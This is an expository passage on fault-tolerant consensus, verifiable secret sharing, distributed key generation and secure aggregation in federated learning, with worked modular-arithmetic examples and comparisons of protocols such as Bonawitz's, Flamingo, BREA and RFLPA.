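Reliable broadcast lets a faulty sender leave everyone waiting. A file server cannot work like that, and if several computers hold copies of the files, they must also process all requests in the same order. Castro and Liskov designed a protocol for such a group of *replicas*. One replica, the *primary*, proposes the order, and the others, the *backups*, replace it if it fails. With four replicas, of which one may be faulty, a request goes through these steps:

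1. A client sends a signed request to the primary.
2. In the *pre-prepare* phase, the primary gives the request a sequence number and announces both to the backups.
3. In the *prepare* phase, each backup that accepts the announcement says so to all the other replicas. It accepts only one request for each number under the same primary. Once a replica knows that three replicas, including the primary, support the same request and number, it treats the request as prepared.
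4. In the *commit* phase, each replica that has prepared the request tells all the others. A replica with three such messages, counting its own, carries out the request.
5. The replicas reply to the client, which accepts a result once two replicas have sent it.

Quorum intersection prevents honest replicas from preparing two different requests with the same number under one primary. They still need the commit phase because the primary may change. A replica that has prepared a request has no evidence that any other replica has. Three commit messages show that at least two honest replicas have prepared it.

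If a backup's timer runs out while it waits for a request, it stops cooperating with the primary and sends the next primary evidence of the requests it has prepared. The new primary needs this evidence from three replicas to start. If two honest replicas prepared a request, any three of the four replicas include at least one of them, so the request keeps its number. The replicas double the waiting time whenever a replacement fails, and they take turns as primary, so there can be at most f faulty primaries in a row.

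Castro and Liskov's protocol needs timing assumptions only to make progress, not to give correct results. They criticised two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, for relying on time limits to stay correct. An attacker could slow down honest computers, which is usually easier than taking control of them, until the others treated them as faulty and excluded them.

Castro and Liskov built a file service on their protocol, and on a standard benchmark it was only 3% slower than an ordinary, unreplicated server. They had not yet implemented the replacement of a failed primary, so the figure covers only normal operation.

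The protocol does not check whether a request is harmful. A malicious client with permission to write can fill a shared file with garbage, and every honest replica will store the same garbage. The protocol also lets every replica see the data, so a faulty one may leak it. Castro and Liskov suggested using secret sharing to protect data that the replicas only have to store.

### The complaint round

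Reliable broadcast gives all participants the same commitments, but the dealer sends each share privately, so it can still send one recipient a bad share or none at all. The recipient can prove cheating with a signed bad share, but has no such proof if the share never arrives.

Protocols usually handle missing or invalid shares with a *complaint round*. A recipient whose share is missing or fails the check broadcasts a complaint, and the dealer must respond by broadcasting the share. The others check it against the commitments. If it passes, the recipient uses it, but if it fails or the dealer misses the deadline, everyone disqualifies the dealer.

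Suppose client A sent participant 3 the false share 4. After the complaint, A can publish the correct share, 3, and stay in the group. If it publishes 4 again or publishes nothing, the group excludes it.

A recipient can also complain falsely to make an honest dealer publish a share, but the dishonest participants learn nothing new because they already know that share. If fewer than t participants are dishonest, false complaints can't make the dealer publish enough shares to reveal its secret. At least one of any t complaining recipients is then honest, so the group can disqualify the dealer without waiting for its answers.

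### Dealers who choose whether to count

In *distributed key generation*, several participants create a key pair together. Everyone knows the public key, but each participant holds only one share of the private key. In Pedersen's protocol, each participant acts as a dealer, picking a random secret s, sharing it by Feldman's method and publishing the commitments, including gˢ. After a complaint round, each participant adds the shares it received from the remaining dealers. The private key is the sum of those dealers' secrets, and the public key is the product of their values gˢ.

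In 1999 Rosario Gennaro, Stanislaw Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin published a flaw in this protocol. Each dealer publishes gˢ for its secret s before the complaint round determines whose contributions count. A cheating dealer can therefore compute the public key with and without its own contribution, then decide whether to stay in.

Suppose A, B and C are the only dealers and publish 9, 16 and 8. An accomplice of A complains that it has not received a share. If A answers correctly, the public key is 9 · 16 · 8, which is 2 modulo 23. If A stays silent, the others disqualify it, and the key is 16 · 8, which is 13 modulo 23. A can therefore make the key even by answering the complaint or odd by staying silent.

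If half of all keys have the property that A wants, an honest run produces such a key half the time. A succeeds three times out of four, because it fails only if both candidates lack the property. A does not learn the private key this way. But security proofs for encryption and signature schemes usually rely on the key being random, so those proofs no longer apply.

Gennaro and colleagues' remedy is to fix the set of dealers before anyone reveals a value that depends on the key:

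- Each dealer first shares its secret with Pedersen's perfectly hiding commitments. The complaint round then settles which dealers count.
- Only after that do the remaining dealers publish their values gˢ. Recipients check these against their shares. If a dealer publishes a false value or refuses to publish one, the others pool their shares, rebuild its secret and include it anyway.

A dealer that dislikes the result can no longer withdraw its contribution, just as a participant in the verifiable coin flip cannot take back its bit. This protection requires extra computation and communication, and some systems don't need it. In the journal version, *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (2007), Gennaro and colleagues showed that Pedersen's original protocol is good enough for certain schemes, including one that lets a group produce Schnorr signatures, a common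 kind of signature based on discrete logarithms.

In federated learning, a client that can see other contributions before submitting its own has a similar advantage.

### Silent or slow

A complaint round needs a deadline. In an asynchronous network, a missing share may still be on its way, so participant 3 cannot show that A failed to send it, and the others do not know whether to disqualify A or keep waiting.

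Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that, without a limit on delays, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group reaches a decision if even one member may stop without warning. The result holds even if nobody lies and the network delivers every message correctly.

In the proof, participants each start with 0 or 1 and must agree on one of the two. Suppose the starting values always determined the outcome. If we change one participant's value at a time to turn a set of values that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, some single change must flip the outcome. But if that participant stops before sending anything, the others can't tell the two cases apart and must decide the same way in both. So for at least one set of starting values, the outcome also depends on which messages arrive when. Fischer and colleagues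 then showed that some order of delivery keeps the outcome undecided forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

Some protocols get around this result by using random choices, so that they finish with probability 1. Castro and Liskov instead assume that delays do not keep growing faster than the replicas' waiting times. Bracha's broadcast avoids the problem because it isn't required to finish if the sender is faulty.

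Kate, Miller and Yurek (2019) explain in *Asynchronous Verifiable Secret Sharing with Optimal Resilience and Linear Amortized Overhead* that participants in a synchronous network can wait until all n have confirmed their shares from the dealer, or give up. In an asynchronous network, they have to go ahead after n − f confirmations, f of which may be false. With four participants and f = 1, three confirmations may mean that only two honest participants hold valid shares, while a third has none.

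### Getting a share without the dealer

Nobody can force the dealer to answer, so that third participant needs help from the others. But if participants 1 and 2 sent it their shares, it could rebuild the secret.

Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2002) solved this with a polynomial in two variables. A simplified example uses client A's secret, 5, and the polynomial

F(x, y) = 5 + 3x + 3y + 2xy (mod 11).

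Each participant i receives the line F(i, y), and its share is that line's value at y = 0. Participant 1 gets 8 + 5y, participant 2 gets 7y, and participant 3 should get 3 + 9y, so their shares are 8, 0 and 3 as before.

If participant 3 receives nothing from the dealer, participants 1 and 2 each send it the value of their own line at 3, which is 1 for participant 1 and 10 for participant 2. Because F(1, 3) = F(3, 1) and F(2, 3) = F(3, 2), these are also the values of participant 3's line at 1 and 2. Participant 3 can find the line from them, and its share is 2 · 1 − 10, which is 3 modulo 11. It learns only points on the line it should already have had. The dealer also commits to the polynomial, so participant 3 can check each point and reject a false one.

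*Asynchronous verifiable secret sharing* of this kind guarantees the following, as long as fewer than a third of the participants are faulty:

- If the dealer is honest, every honest participant eventually receives a valid share, and the faulty ones learn nothing about the secret.
- If any honest participant finishes, there is one fixed secret, and every honest participant eventually receives a valid share of it.

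Some definitions require only that the participants can later rebuild one fixed secret. *Asynchronous complete secret sharing* also guarantees that every honest participant ends up with its own share. Participants who want to add up many clients' shares need this guarantee, because a participant that lacks one client's share cannot compute its part of the sum. Kate and colleagues add that participants may have to take irreversible steps, such as revealing an intermediate result, and must first know that the shares will be available.

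Cachin and colleagues used their scheme to build a Byzantine agreement protocol efficient enough for practical use in asynchronous networks. They also gave a protocol for periodically refreshing the shares of a key, so that an attacker can't combine shares stolen before a refresh with shares stolen after it.

None of this helps if the dealer never sends enough for anyone to finish. The participants then wait without knowing whether the dealer is dishonest or slow. A group adding up many secrets has to start with the sharings that have finished and agree separately on which those are.

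Kate and colleagues also removed the need for the dealer to answer complaints. The dealer encrypts each participant's share, and the participants jointly store all the encrypted shares as coded fragments, from which any f + 1 honest participants can rebuild them. Every honest participant can therefore retrieve the data meant for it. If the data is invalid, the participant reveals its decryption key so that everyone else can decrypt the same data and see that the dealer cheated. In practice, this would be a key used only for this sharing.

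The participants with valid shares then help the others, using a polynomial in two variables as Cachin and colleagues did. They no longer have to keep these shares confidential, because only an honest dealer's secret needs protection and an honest dealer would not have sent invalid data. A client that cheats as a dealer therefore risks exposing its own secret.

### Seven protocols compared

Designers have since proposed many asynchronous protocols, but most tested only their own, each on different machines. *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing* (Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues, 2026) compares several under equal conditions. The team collected 193 papers on verifiable secret sharing, found 35 with an asynchronous protocol of the kind they wanted, and programmed seven representative ones in a common framework. They ran these on 20 identical machines with 10 to 100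 participants, sharing between 1 and 50 secrets of 32 bytes at a time.

In one set of runs, everyone was honest. In the other, the dealer sent wrong shares, or none, to up to f − 1 participants and behaved correctly towards the rest, while other faulty participants stayed silent to delay the run.

The protocols differ mainly in when they do the work of protecting against a bad dealer. LightAVSS is optimistic, so a participant with a valid share finishes as soon as enough others have voted, and only a participant without one complains and rebuilds it with the others' help. With 100 participants and an honest dealer, sharing one secret took 170 milliseconds. With a faulty dealer it took 2.64 seconds, about 15 times as long, and the total computing time rose from 15 to 102 seconds.

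SimplAVSS handles missing shares without a separate recovery step. The dealer collects signed confirmations from 2f + 1 participants, then broadcasts them along with the shares of everyone who did not sign. Publishing up to f shares is safe because the f faulty participants can add only their own f shares, for a total of at most 2f, and rebuilding the secret takes 2f + 1. Sharing one secret took about 145 milliseconds with an honest dealer and 134 with a faulty one.

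Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues also increased the load until each protocol's throughput stopped rising. The table gives this maximum in secrets shared per second by 60 participants, first with an honest dealer and then with the faulty one.

| Protocol | How participants deal with a bad or missing share | One secret at a time | 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightAVSS | The recipient complains and the others help it | 23 → 6 | 300 → 50 |
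| SimplAVSS | The dealer publishes unconfirmed shares | 21 → 22 | 150 → 150 |
| GoSSamer | The others pass on the dealer's original data | 22 → 21 | 1,050 → 1,000 |
| hbACSS | The recipient reveals a key to prove the fault, and the others help it | 10 → 11 | 150 → 150 |
| HoneyB | Everyone receives and checks all encrypted shares | 6 → 6 | not tested |
| Haven | Each participant rebuilds its share from the others' echoes | 5 → 5 | not tested |

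The seventh protocol, Bingo, always shares f + 1 secrets together. With 61 participants, it managed 60 secrets per second with either dealer.

HoneyB and Haven are slow even when the dealer is honest, but cheating doesn't slow them further. GoSSamer sends far more data than SimplAVSS but handles batches much faster, because participants check shares mainly with hash functions, which take little computation. LightAVSS also uses hashes. The other five depend on discrete logarithms or closely related problems being hard, so the recent doubts about elliptic curves affect them directly.

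The test covers one kind of bad dealer, which is not the worst case, and does not try every way of equivocating or delaying messages. The machines also shared a very fast network, which favours protocols with many successive messages. LightAVSS needs nine steps even with an honest dealer, so if each message took 100 milliseconds to arrive, one sharing would take at least 0.9 seconds instead of 0.17.

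All these speeds are low for sharing a whole gradient. At 1,050 secrets per second, a client would need about 16 minutes to share a million entries one by one, although larger batches and several entries per secret would shorten this. The key from which a client generates its masks, however, fits into a single secret.

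## 2017 to 2020: Secure aggregation for phones and the late message problem

In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each client generates its masks from two short secrets. It splits those secrets into shares for the other clients and uploads its gradient once, in masked form. Splitting the gradient itself would require sending every other client a share as long as the gradient, which is too much data for a phone. With 1,024 clients, the shares that one client sends total about 65 kilobytes, while a gradient with a million 16-bit entries takes up two megabytes.

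Phones generally cannot contact each other directly, so the server relays every message between them. Because the clients encrypt and authenticate these messages, the server cannot read or change them, but it can fail to deliver them.

### Five exchanges with the server

Two clients can agree on a common mask without sending it to each other, using *Diffie–Hellman key agreement*. In the small group from the earlier examples, the powers of 2 modulo 23, client 1 picks the private key 7 and publishes 2⁷, which is 13. Client 3 picks 10 and publishes 2¹⁰, which is 12. Client 1 then computes 12⁷ and client 3 computes 13¹⁰. Both get 16, because both results equal 2⁷⁰ modulo 23. The server sees only 13 and 12, and with numbers of realistic size it would have to compute a discrete logarithm to find the mask.

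Both clients feed this number into a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short *seed* into a list of any length that looks random. The same seed always gives the same list, so the two clients now have the same mask. One training round then takes five exchanges with the server:

1. **Keys.** Each client creates two key pairs, one for encrypting shares and one for masks. It signs the two public keys and sends them to the server, which passes them on to everyone.
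2. **Shares.** Each client draws a random seed for a mask of its own, which no other client knows. It splits this seed and its private masking key by Shamir's method, encrypts one share of each for every other client, and sends them through the server.
3. **Masked gradients.** Each client works out its common mask with every client whose shares it has received. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its gradient and the other subtracts it. Each client also adds its own mask, then sends the result to the server. Anyone who has not answered by the deadline counts as a dropout.
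4. **Consistency check.** The server sends the clients a list of the survivors, meaning those whose masked gradients have arrived. Each client signs the list, and the server passes the signatures round. A client continues only if at least t clients have signed the same list that it received.
5. **Unmasking.** For each survivor, the clients send the server their shares of the seed for its own mask. For each client that dropped out between the second and third exchanges, they send shares of its private masking key. The server rebuilds these secrets, recomputes the leftover masks and removes them.

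Each client needs two key pairs because the server may rebuild the masking key of a client that drops out. If the same key also protected the shares, the server could decrypt all the shares that client had received from others.

With secret sharing, any t clients can answer the server for all the missing ones. It would be simpler for the survivors to tell the server which masks they had in common with a dropout, but another client may drop out before it answers. The server would then have to ask again, in the worst case for as many rounds as there are clients. Bonawitz and colleagues point to an earlier protocol for electricity meters, by Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia, that cannot continue if anyone drops out during this recovery step.

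### The late message

Each client's own mask protects it if its message arrives after the deadline. The protocol would compute the correct sum without these masks.

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have single-entry gradients of 3, 5 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 32. Clients 1 and 2 have the common mask 7, clients 1 and 3 have 4, and clients 2 and 3 have 9. The clients' own masks are 6, 1 and 8, and the threshold is two.

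| | Gradient | Own mask | Common masks | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3 | 6 | + 7 + 4 | 20 |
| Client 2 | 5 | 1 | − 7 + 9 | 8 |
| Client 3 | 2 | 8 | − 4 − 9 | 29 |

The masked values add up to 57, which is 25 modulo 32. The common masks have cancelled out. The server rebuilds the three seeds, subtracts 6, 1 and 8, and gets 10, which is 3 + 5 + 2.

Now suppose client 3's message has not arrived by the deadline. The server adds 20 and 8 to get 28, then subtracts the own masks of clients 1 and 2 to get 21. Clients 1 and 2 also send their shares of client 3's masking key. With this key and the public keys of clients 1 and 2, the server recomputes the masks 4 and 9 and subtracts them to get 8, which is 3 + 5.

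Then client 3's message arrives after all. If the clients had used only common masks, the message would be 2 − 4 − 9, which is 21 modulo 32. The server followed the rules when it mistook a slow phone for a missing one, but it already knows the 4 and the 9, so it could add them back and read client 3's gradient, 2.

With client 3's own mask included, the late message is 29. Adding back 4 and 9 gives 10, which is client 3's gradient, 2, plus its own mask, 8. (The three gradients also add up to 10, but only by coincidence.) The server doesn't know the mask, so the gradient could be any number from 0 to 31. Clients 1 and 2 have already sent shares of client 3's masking key, so they will refuse to send shares of the seed for its own mask.

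### A server that lies about dropouts

If clients used only common masks, a dishonest server could unmask client 3's gradient even when it arrived on time, by falsely declaring client 3 missing and asking the other clients for shares of its key. Bonawitz and colleagues' second mask prevents this simple attack, because the server now needs both of client 3's secrets and no honest client will send shares of both.

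The server can still tell different clients different things. With ten clients and a threshold of four, it could tell four clients that client 3 has dropped out and four others that it has survived. The server would then have enough shares to reconstruct both of client 3's secrets. A threshold of more than half the clients prevents this, because there cannot be two separate groups of that size.

Clients that collude with the server can send it shares of both secrets, so they count towards both groups. If c of the n clients collude, the threshold t must satisfy 2t > n + c. A threshold of more than two thirds of the clients is enough if fewer than a third collude. If up to f clients may collude and up to f others may drop out, the group needs at least 3f + 1 clients, as in asynchronous Byzantine agreement.

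*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) explains how a server can also unmask client 3 without asking for client 3's masking key. Either of two keys is enough to compute each common mask, so the server tells some clients that client 3's partners have dropped out, and rebuilds the partners' keys. It tells other clients that client 3 has survived, and rebuilds the seed for client 3's own mask.

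If the threshold t is high enough, the signed list of survivors in the fourth exchange rules out such contradictory accounts, because by quorum intersection two different lists cannot both collect t signatures. The server can still tell every client the same lie, for example that an active client has dropped out. It then gets a sum without that client's gradient, but the sum still covers at least t clients. In the earlier example with 300 clients, a threshold of 201 and 99 colluders, at least 102 gradients in the sum come from non-colluding clients.

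Bonawitz and colleagues prove privacy against a cheating server in the *random oracle model*, which treats a hash function as if it were a perfectly random function. They do not need this assumption to prove privacy against a server that follows the protocol.

### Whose keys are these?

Client 3 learns the other clients' public keys from the server. A dishonest server could generate all of these keys itself and pose as every other client. Client 3 would then encrypt its shares under the server's own keys, and the server could decrypt them all, rebuild both secrets and unmask the gradient.

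The signatures on the keys help only if client 3 knows which signing key belongs to which client. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a *public-key infrastructure*, a directory in which clients register their signing keys and nobody can register a key in someone else's name. The clients can instead trust the server to pass on the first set of keys honestly. After that, the server can only withhold messages and misreport which clients dropped out.

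Google's deployed system did not fully meet this condition in 2023. In *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) describe its guarantees as holding against an honest-but-curious server, but acknowledge that a malicious server might get around them by manipulating the key exchange or adding enough fake clients.

The protocol also assumes that the server cannot compute a private key from a public one. Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype used P-256, one of the elliptic curves whose security the discoveries of late 2026 have put in doubt. If those discoveries make it possible to compute private keys, a server that stored the messages from old rounds could unmask every gradient from those rounds.

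### What the protocol cost in 2017

Bonawitz and colleagues timed a Java prototype on a single processor core, with gradients of 100,000 entries. They left out the signatures and the consistency check, which they expected to add little. They assumed clients dropped out at the worst possible moment, after sending their shares but before sending their masked gradients. The table shows the server's computing time.

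| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

Generating masks took up almost all of this time. For each survivor, the server generates one list of random numbers, the client's own mask. For each dropout, it generates a separate list for every survivor. If 150 of 500 clients drop out, the dropouts alone require 150 × 350 = 52,500 lists. With 500 clients, each dropout added roughly a second of server work, so a client could slow the round by going silent at the right moment. Each client computed for about 0.85 seconds at that size, and dropouts hardly changed that.

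With 1,024 clients and gradients of about a million 16-bit entries, each client transferred 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from the modulus, which has to be large enough for the sum of all the gradients, so each masked entry takes 26 bits instead of 16. The keys and shares add only about 0.11 to the factor, but they matter more in large groups with small models. With 16,384 clients and gradients of the same size, the factor is 3.62.

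### What a dishonest client could still do

In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, a client can corrupt the sum by submitting an out-of-range gradient, dealing inconsistent shares, or sending a false share during unmasking.

Suppose that gradient entries in the example range from 0 to 10, so any three add up to less than 32. If client 3 submits 30 instead of 2, the total of 38 wraps around to 6, and the server sees a plausible sum.

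The server rebuilds every survivor's seed in every round, so a client that deals inconsistent shares of its seed can ruin any sum it takes part in. Suppose the shares of client 3's seed lead the server to the wrong seed, which gives the mask 21 instead of 8. The server then computes 25 − 6 − 1 − 21, which is 29 modulo 32, instead of 10. When participants add up shares of the values themselves, as in Benaloh's elections, a false share shifts the total by some amount. Here the generator turns the wrong seed into a different list of masks, so a single bad share can put random errors into every entry of the sum.

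A client that has dealt its own shares correctly can still submit a false share of another client's secret in the last exchange. This produces the same noise, and the server cannot easily tell whether the dealer or the recipient is to blame. Bonawitz and colleagues note that assigning blame often takes several more rounds of messages and leave the problem to future work.

Feldman's or Pedersen's check would catch inconsistent shares, but the shares determine only the seed and the key, so a client can share both correctly and then mask its gradient with some other list. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) point out in *ACORN* that it would be very inefficient for each client to prove that it had formed its masks correctly, because the proof would have to cover the key agreements and the generator.

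### Fewer partners for each client

In the 2017 protocol, every client exchanges keys and shares with every other client. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Google's description of its system, reports that the server's work grew as a result with the square of the number of clients, which limited a group to a few hundred. For larger rounds, Google ran the protocol separately in many groups and then added the groups' sums without protection, so the server saw each group's sum as well as the total for the round.

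In 2020, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues showed in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* that each client needs only a few partners, called its *neighbours*. Each client picks some others at random, and the server tells everyone who their neighbours are. A client agrees on common masks only with its neighbours and sends shares of its two secrets only to them. To unmask the sum, the server asks each client for shares of its neighbours' secrets. The number of neighbours grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of clients.

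The choice of neighbours affects privacy. Suppose four clients used only two common masks, one shared by clients 1 and 2 and the other by clients 3 and 4. The masks would cancel within each pair, so the server could compute two sums of two gradients instead of one sum of four. Dropouts can also split a group that was connected at the start. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues considered having each client share masks with fewer partners, but they worried that a dishonest server that knew who shared masks could use that knowledge to choose which clients to drop.

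This is unlikely to succeed if each client has enough random neighbours. In Bell and colleagues' protocol, with 10,000 clients, of which up to 5% may be corrupt and another 5% may drop out, each client communicates with only 3% of the others, about 300. Each client is then guaranteed that the server adds its gradient to those of at least 5,000 others. If the server is merely curious, a billion clients could take part, each with the same computation and communication as in the 2017 protocol with a thousand clients.

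To guard against false shares, clients also send the server a hash of each of their secrets as a commitment. Because the secrets are long and random, nobody can recover them from the hashes by guessing. The server can then tell when it has rebuilt a secret wrongly. But as Ma and colleagues note, it may still be unable to rebuild the right one, because the shares it has are not always enough to correct the errors.

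The sparse version gives a weaker guarantee against a malicious server because clients compare dropout lists only with their neighbours, and so don't check that the whole group has the same list. Ma and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 clients, 20% of them corrupt and 20% dropping out, a malicious server could learn the sums of two separate subsets. Each sum would still cover many clients, but the two together would reveal more than a single sum.

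In both versions, clients cannot reuse their keys in the next round. If client 3 drops out of one round, the server rebuilds its masking key. If client 3 then took part in the next round with the same key, the server would also rebuild the seed for client 3's own mask and could read its gradient. This is the late message problem spread over two rounds. Clients therefore have to set up new keys and shares every round, and Ma and colleagues put a full training session at 500 to 10,000 rounds.

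*Flamingo* avoids the repeated setup by assigning the unmasking to a small, randomly chosen group of clients, the *decryptors*, who hold shares of a long-lived key. Every other client sends one message per round, containing its masked gradient and the encrypted seeds of its masks. The decryptors create their key with an adapted version of Gennaro and colleagues' key generation protocol. That protocol needs a reliable broadcast channel, but in *Flamingo* all messages pass through a server that may drop them, so the decryptors abort if expected messages are missing. In a test, training a network on handwritten characters took about 40 minutes with *Flamingo* and roughly 3.5 hours with the sparse protocol.

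### What companies use in 2026

According to Gascón and Raykova's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale. One use was Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that guesses how much text a user wants to select. In 2023, Hartmann and Kairouz reported that this system ran a protocol whose overhead per client grows logarithmically, and that it also summed the clients' performance statistics securely. The system automatically adjusted the deadline for slow phones. Phones added random noise to their gradients to limit what the sum could reveal about any one person.

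Other organisations can get both versions of the protocol from Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols* documentation describes the 2017 protocol as a special case of the sparse one.

Gascón and Raykova write that requiring phones to stay online through several exchanges has held back wider use of secure aggregation. To remove this requirement, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) designed *Willow*, a protocol in which each contributing client sends a single message whenever it is ready.

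Google has now moved its keyboard, Gboard, to a different approach. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. The data can be decrypted only inside *trusted execution environments*, or *enclaves*, which are protected areas of a processor that even the computer's operator should not be able to look into. An enclave can also prove which program it is running. Before uploading anything, a phone checks a public log for the list of programs that may process its data. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, gives the decryption keys only to those programs.

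In the new system, clients don't share secrets or mask anything, and a slow phone no longer holds up a round. Under the old system, Google trained a Japanese keyboard model for 38 days, and only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but didn't finish it. Under the new system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data in about six days, and the training used all of it. The comparison covers the two systems as a whole, so it does not show how much of the old system's problems came from secure aggregation.

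The new approach has so far handled only small models of up to 10 million parameters, and its privacy depends on the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding *side channels*, which leak information through an enclave's behavior, such as its timing.

Gascón and Raykova's own system therefore combines both kinds of protection. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and a server adds the messages up inside an enclave without decrypting them individually. The system still uses secret sharing, but only small committees of clients hold shares of the information the server needs to decrypt the sum, so most phones take no part in it. The encryption relies on lattice problems instead of discrete logarithms. Google is using the system to collect statistics about SafetyCore, an Android service that helps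 protect users from unwanted content, rather than to train models.

Daly and colleagues describe an earlier Meta system, Papaya, in which phones compute their gradients independently and upload them when ready, and enclaves on the server add them up.

On its help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*, Google tells users that federated learning does not send Google the text they type, only what the technology has learned from that text. This describes the old system better than the new one, in which encrypted training data leaves the phone. Enclaves now compute the gradients, so a dishonest client can no longer submit an arbitrary gradient, but it can still upload invented text.

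## 2020 to 2026: Sharing the gradient itself and checking its content

In Google's protocols for phones, clients split only short secrets and mask their gradients, which hides harmful gradients as well as honest ones. In 2020, researchers began to publish systems in which clients split the whole gradient instead. This requires sending far more data, but the recipients can compute on the shares, so together they can test a gradient that none of them can see.

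A test may establish one of three things:

- The shares are consistent: any large enough group of recipients would rebuild the same gradient.
- The gradient is in range: it satisfies a published condition, such as a maximum size.
- The gradient is honest: the client computed it from its own real data, as the protocol prescribes.

Feldman's and Pedersen's checks show that a client's shares are consistent, and zero-knowledge proofs can show that its gradient is within an allowed range. It is harder to check that the client computed the gradient honestly, because only the client knows its data. Designers therefore look for signs of dishonesty, for example by comparing clients' gradients with each other.

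### Distances between hidden gradients

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), by Jinhyun So, Başak Güler and Salman Avestimehr, introduced BREA, a system that makes such comparisons on shares. Each client splits every entry of its gradient by Shamir's method and sends every other client one share of each entry. It also publishes commitments like Feldman's, so recipients can reject inconsistent shares. A dishonest client can still share a harmful gradient correctly, so the clients also use their shares to measure how far apart the gradients are. Honest clients start from the same model and, ideally, have similar data, so their gradients should be close together.

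The squared distance between two gradients is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Suppose clients A and B have single-entry gradients, 5 and 4, and share them modulo 11 with a threshold of two, as in the earlier example. Each participant subtracts its share of one gradient from its share of the other and squares the result.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
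|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's gradient | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of B's gradient | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The differences lie on a line, so their squares lie on a parabola, which takes three points to rebuild. With three participants, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, and the result is 3 · 4 − 3 · 3 + 9 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, the squared distance between 5 and 4. For gradients with a million entries, each participant adds up a million squares and submits only the total.

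A distance takes almost twice as many answers as a sum because squaring doubles the degree of the polynomial. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) presents a protocol that computes distances in the same way. If up to z clients may pool their shares and up to b may submit false results, its server needs 2(z + b) + 1 answers. With 100 clients and z = b = 20, it needs 81.

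The server then applies *Multi-Krum*. For each gradient, it adds up its distances to the nearest other gradients, and it keeps the gradients with the smallest totals. The clients add up their shares of those gradients, and the server rebuilds the sum.

The server now learns more than the sum. Egger and Bitar point out that BREA also reveals the distance between every pair of gradients. These distances determine how the gradients lie relative to each other, so the server may be able to tell which clients have similar data. The squares also reveal information about the random numbers used to make the shares. In the example, the parabola is (1 − 3x)², and someone who knows it can work out the slope 3 as well as the distance. In Egger and Bitar's scheme, clients hide the random numbers by adding a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero.

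The simplified form of Feldman's check would let anyone recover gradient entries by trying all their possible values. Pedersen's commitments avoid this problem.

BREA also requires each client to send every other client a set of shares as long as its gradient. With 100 clients, each one uploads roughly a hundred times as much data as it would without protection. The system assumes that clients can contact each other directly, which phones generally cannot do.

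*ByzSecAgg* (2023) keeps the distance test but reduces traffic by putting several gradient entries into one share. Its clients share their gradients in two rounds, so a client could cheat by using a harmless gradient in one round and a harmful one in the other. A *vector commitment*, a single short commitment to a list of numbers, prevents this by binding the client to the same gradient in both rounds.

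Distance tests work less well when clients have different kinds of data. A hospital with unusual patients can produce an honest gradient that lies far from all the others. Egger and Bitar add that Multi-Krum has resisted attacks in experiments but has no proven guarantee. They mix each gradient with its nearest neighbours before the test, which made training more robust against several attacks when clients' data differed. The server still learns the distances, and the amount of data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients. Their privacy proof assumes that no client colludes with the server.

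### Packed shares and a similarity score

Shamir's scheme hides one secret, the polynomial's value at zero. *Packed* secret sharing places secrets at several points of the same polynomial, so one share covers several gradient entries. If a polynomial of degree d contains l secrets, any d + 1 shares are enough to reconstruct all of them, and any d − l + 1 shares reveal nothing. A number of shares between these two can reveal something about the secrets, so packing reduces traffic but weakens protection against collusion.

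*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) replaced BREA's plain shares with packed ones. In its tests, each polynomial's degree was 40% of the number of clients, and the number of secrets it held was 10%. With 1,000 clients, one polynomial therefore covers 100 entries, and up to 301 colluding clients learn nothing from their shares. Without packing, a polynomial of the same degree would protect against up to 400 colluding clients.

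With these settings, a client sends about ten numbers per gradient entry in total, regardless of how many clients take part. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, the traffic per client stayed at about 82.5 megabytes. That was at least 75% less than with BREA, and the reduction reached 99.3% with 2,000 clients.

The commitments are also shorter. Feldman's dealer publishes one value per coefficient, or 401 values for a polynomial of degree 400. RFLPA uses a method that Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010, in which a single short value commits the dealer to the whole polynomial. Each share comes with a *witness*, a second short value that the recipient uses to check the share. Someone has to create the public parameters from a secret number and then destroy that number, because a dealer who knew it could make false shares pass the check. The method uses elliptic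 curves, so the doubts that arose in late 2026 apply to it too.

RFLPA doesn't compare clients with each other. The server trains on a small collection of clean data, perhaps 200 examples, and sends the resulting gradient g₀ to all the clients. Each client scales its own gradient gᵢ to the same length and shares the result. The clients then help the server compute a score for each gradient:

scoreᵢ = max(0, (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)).

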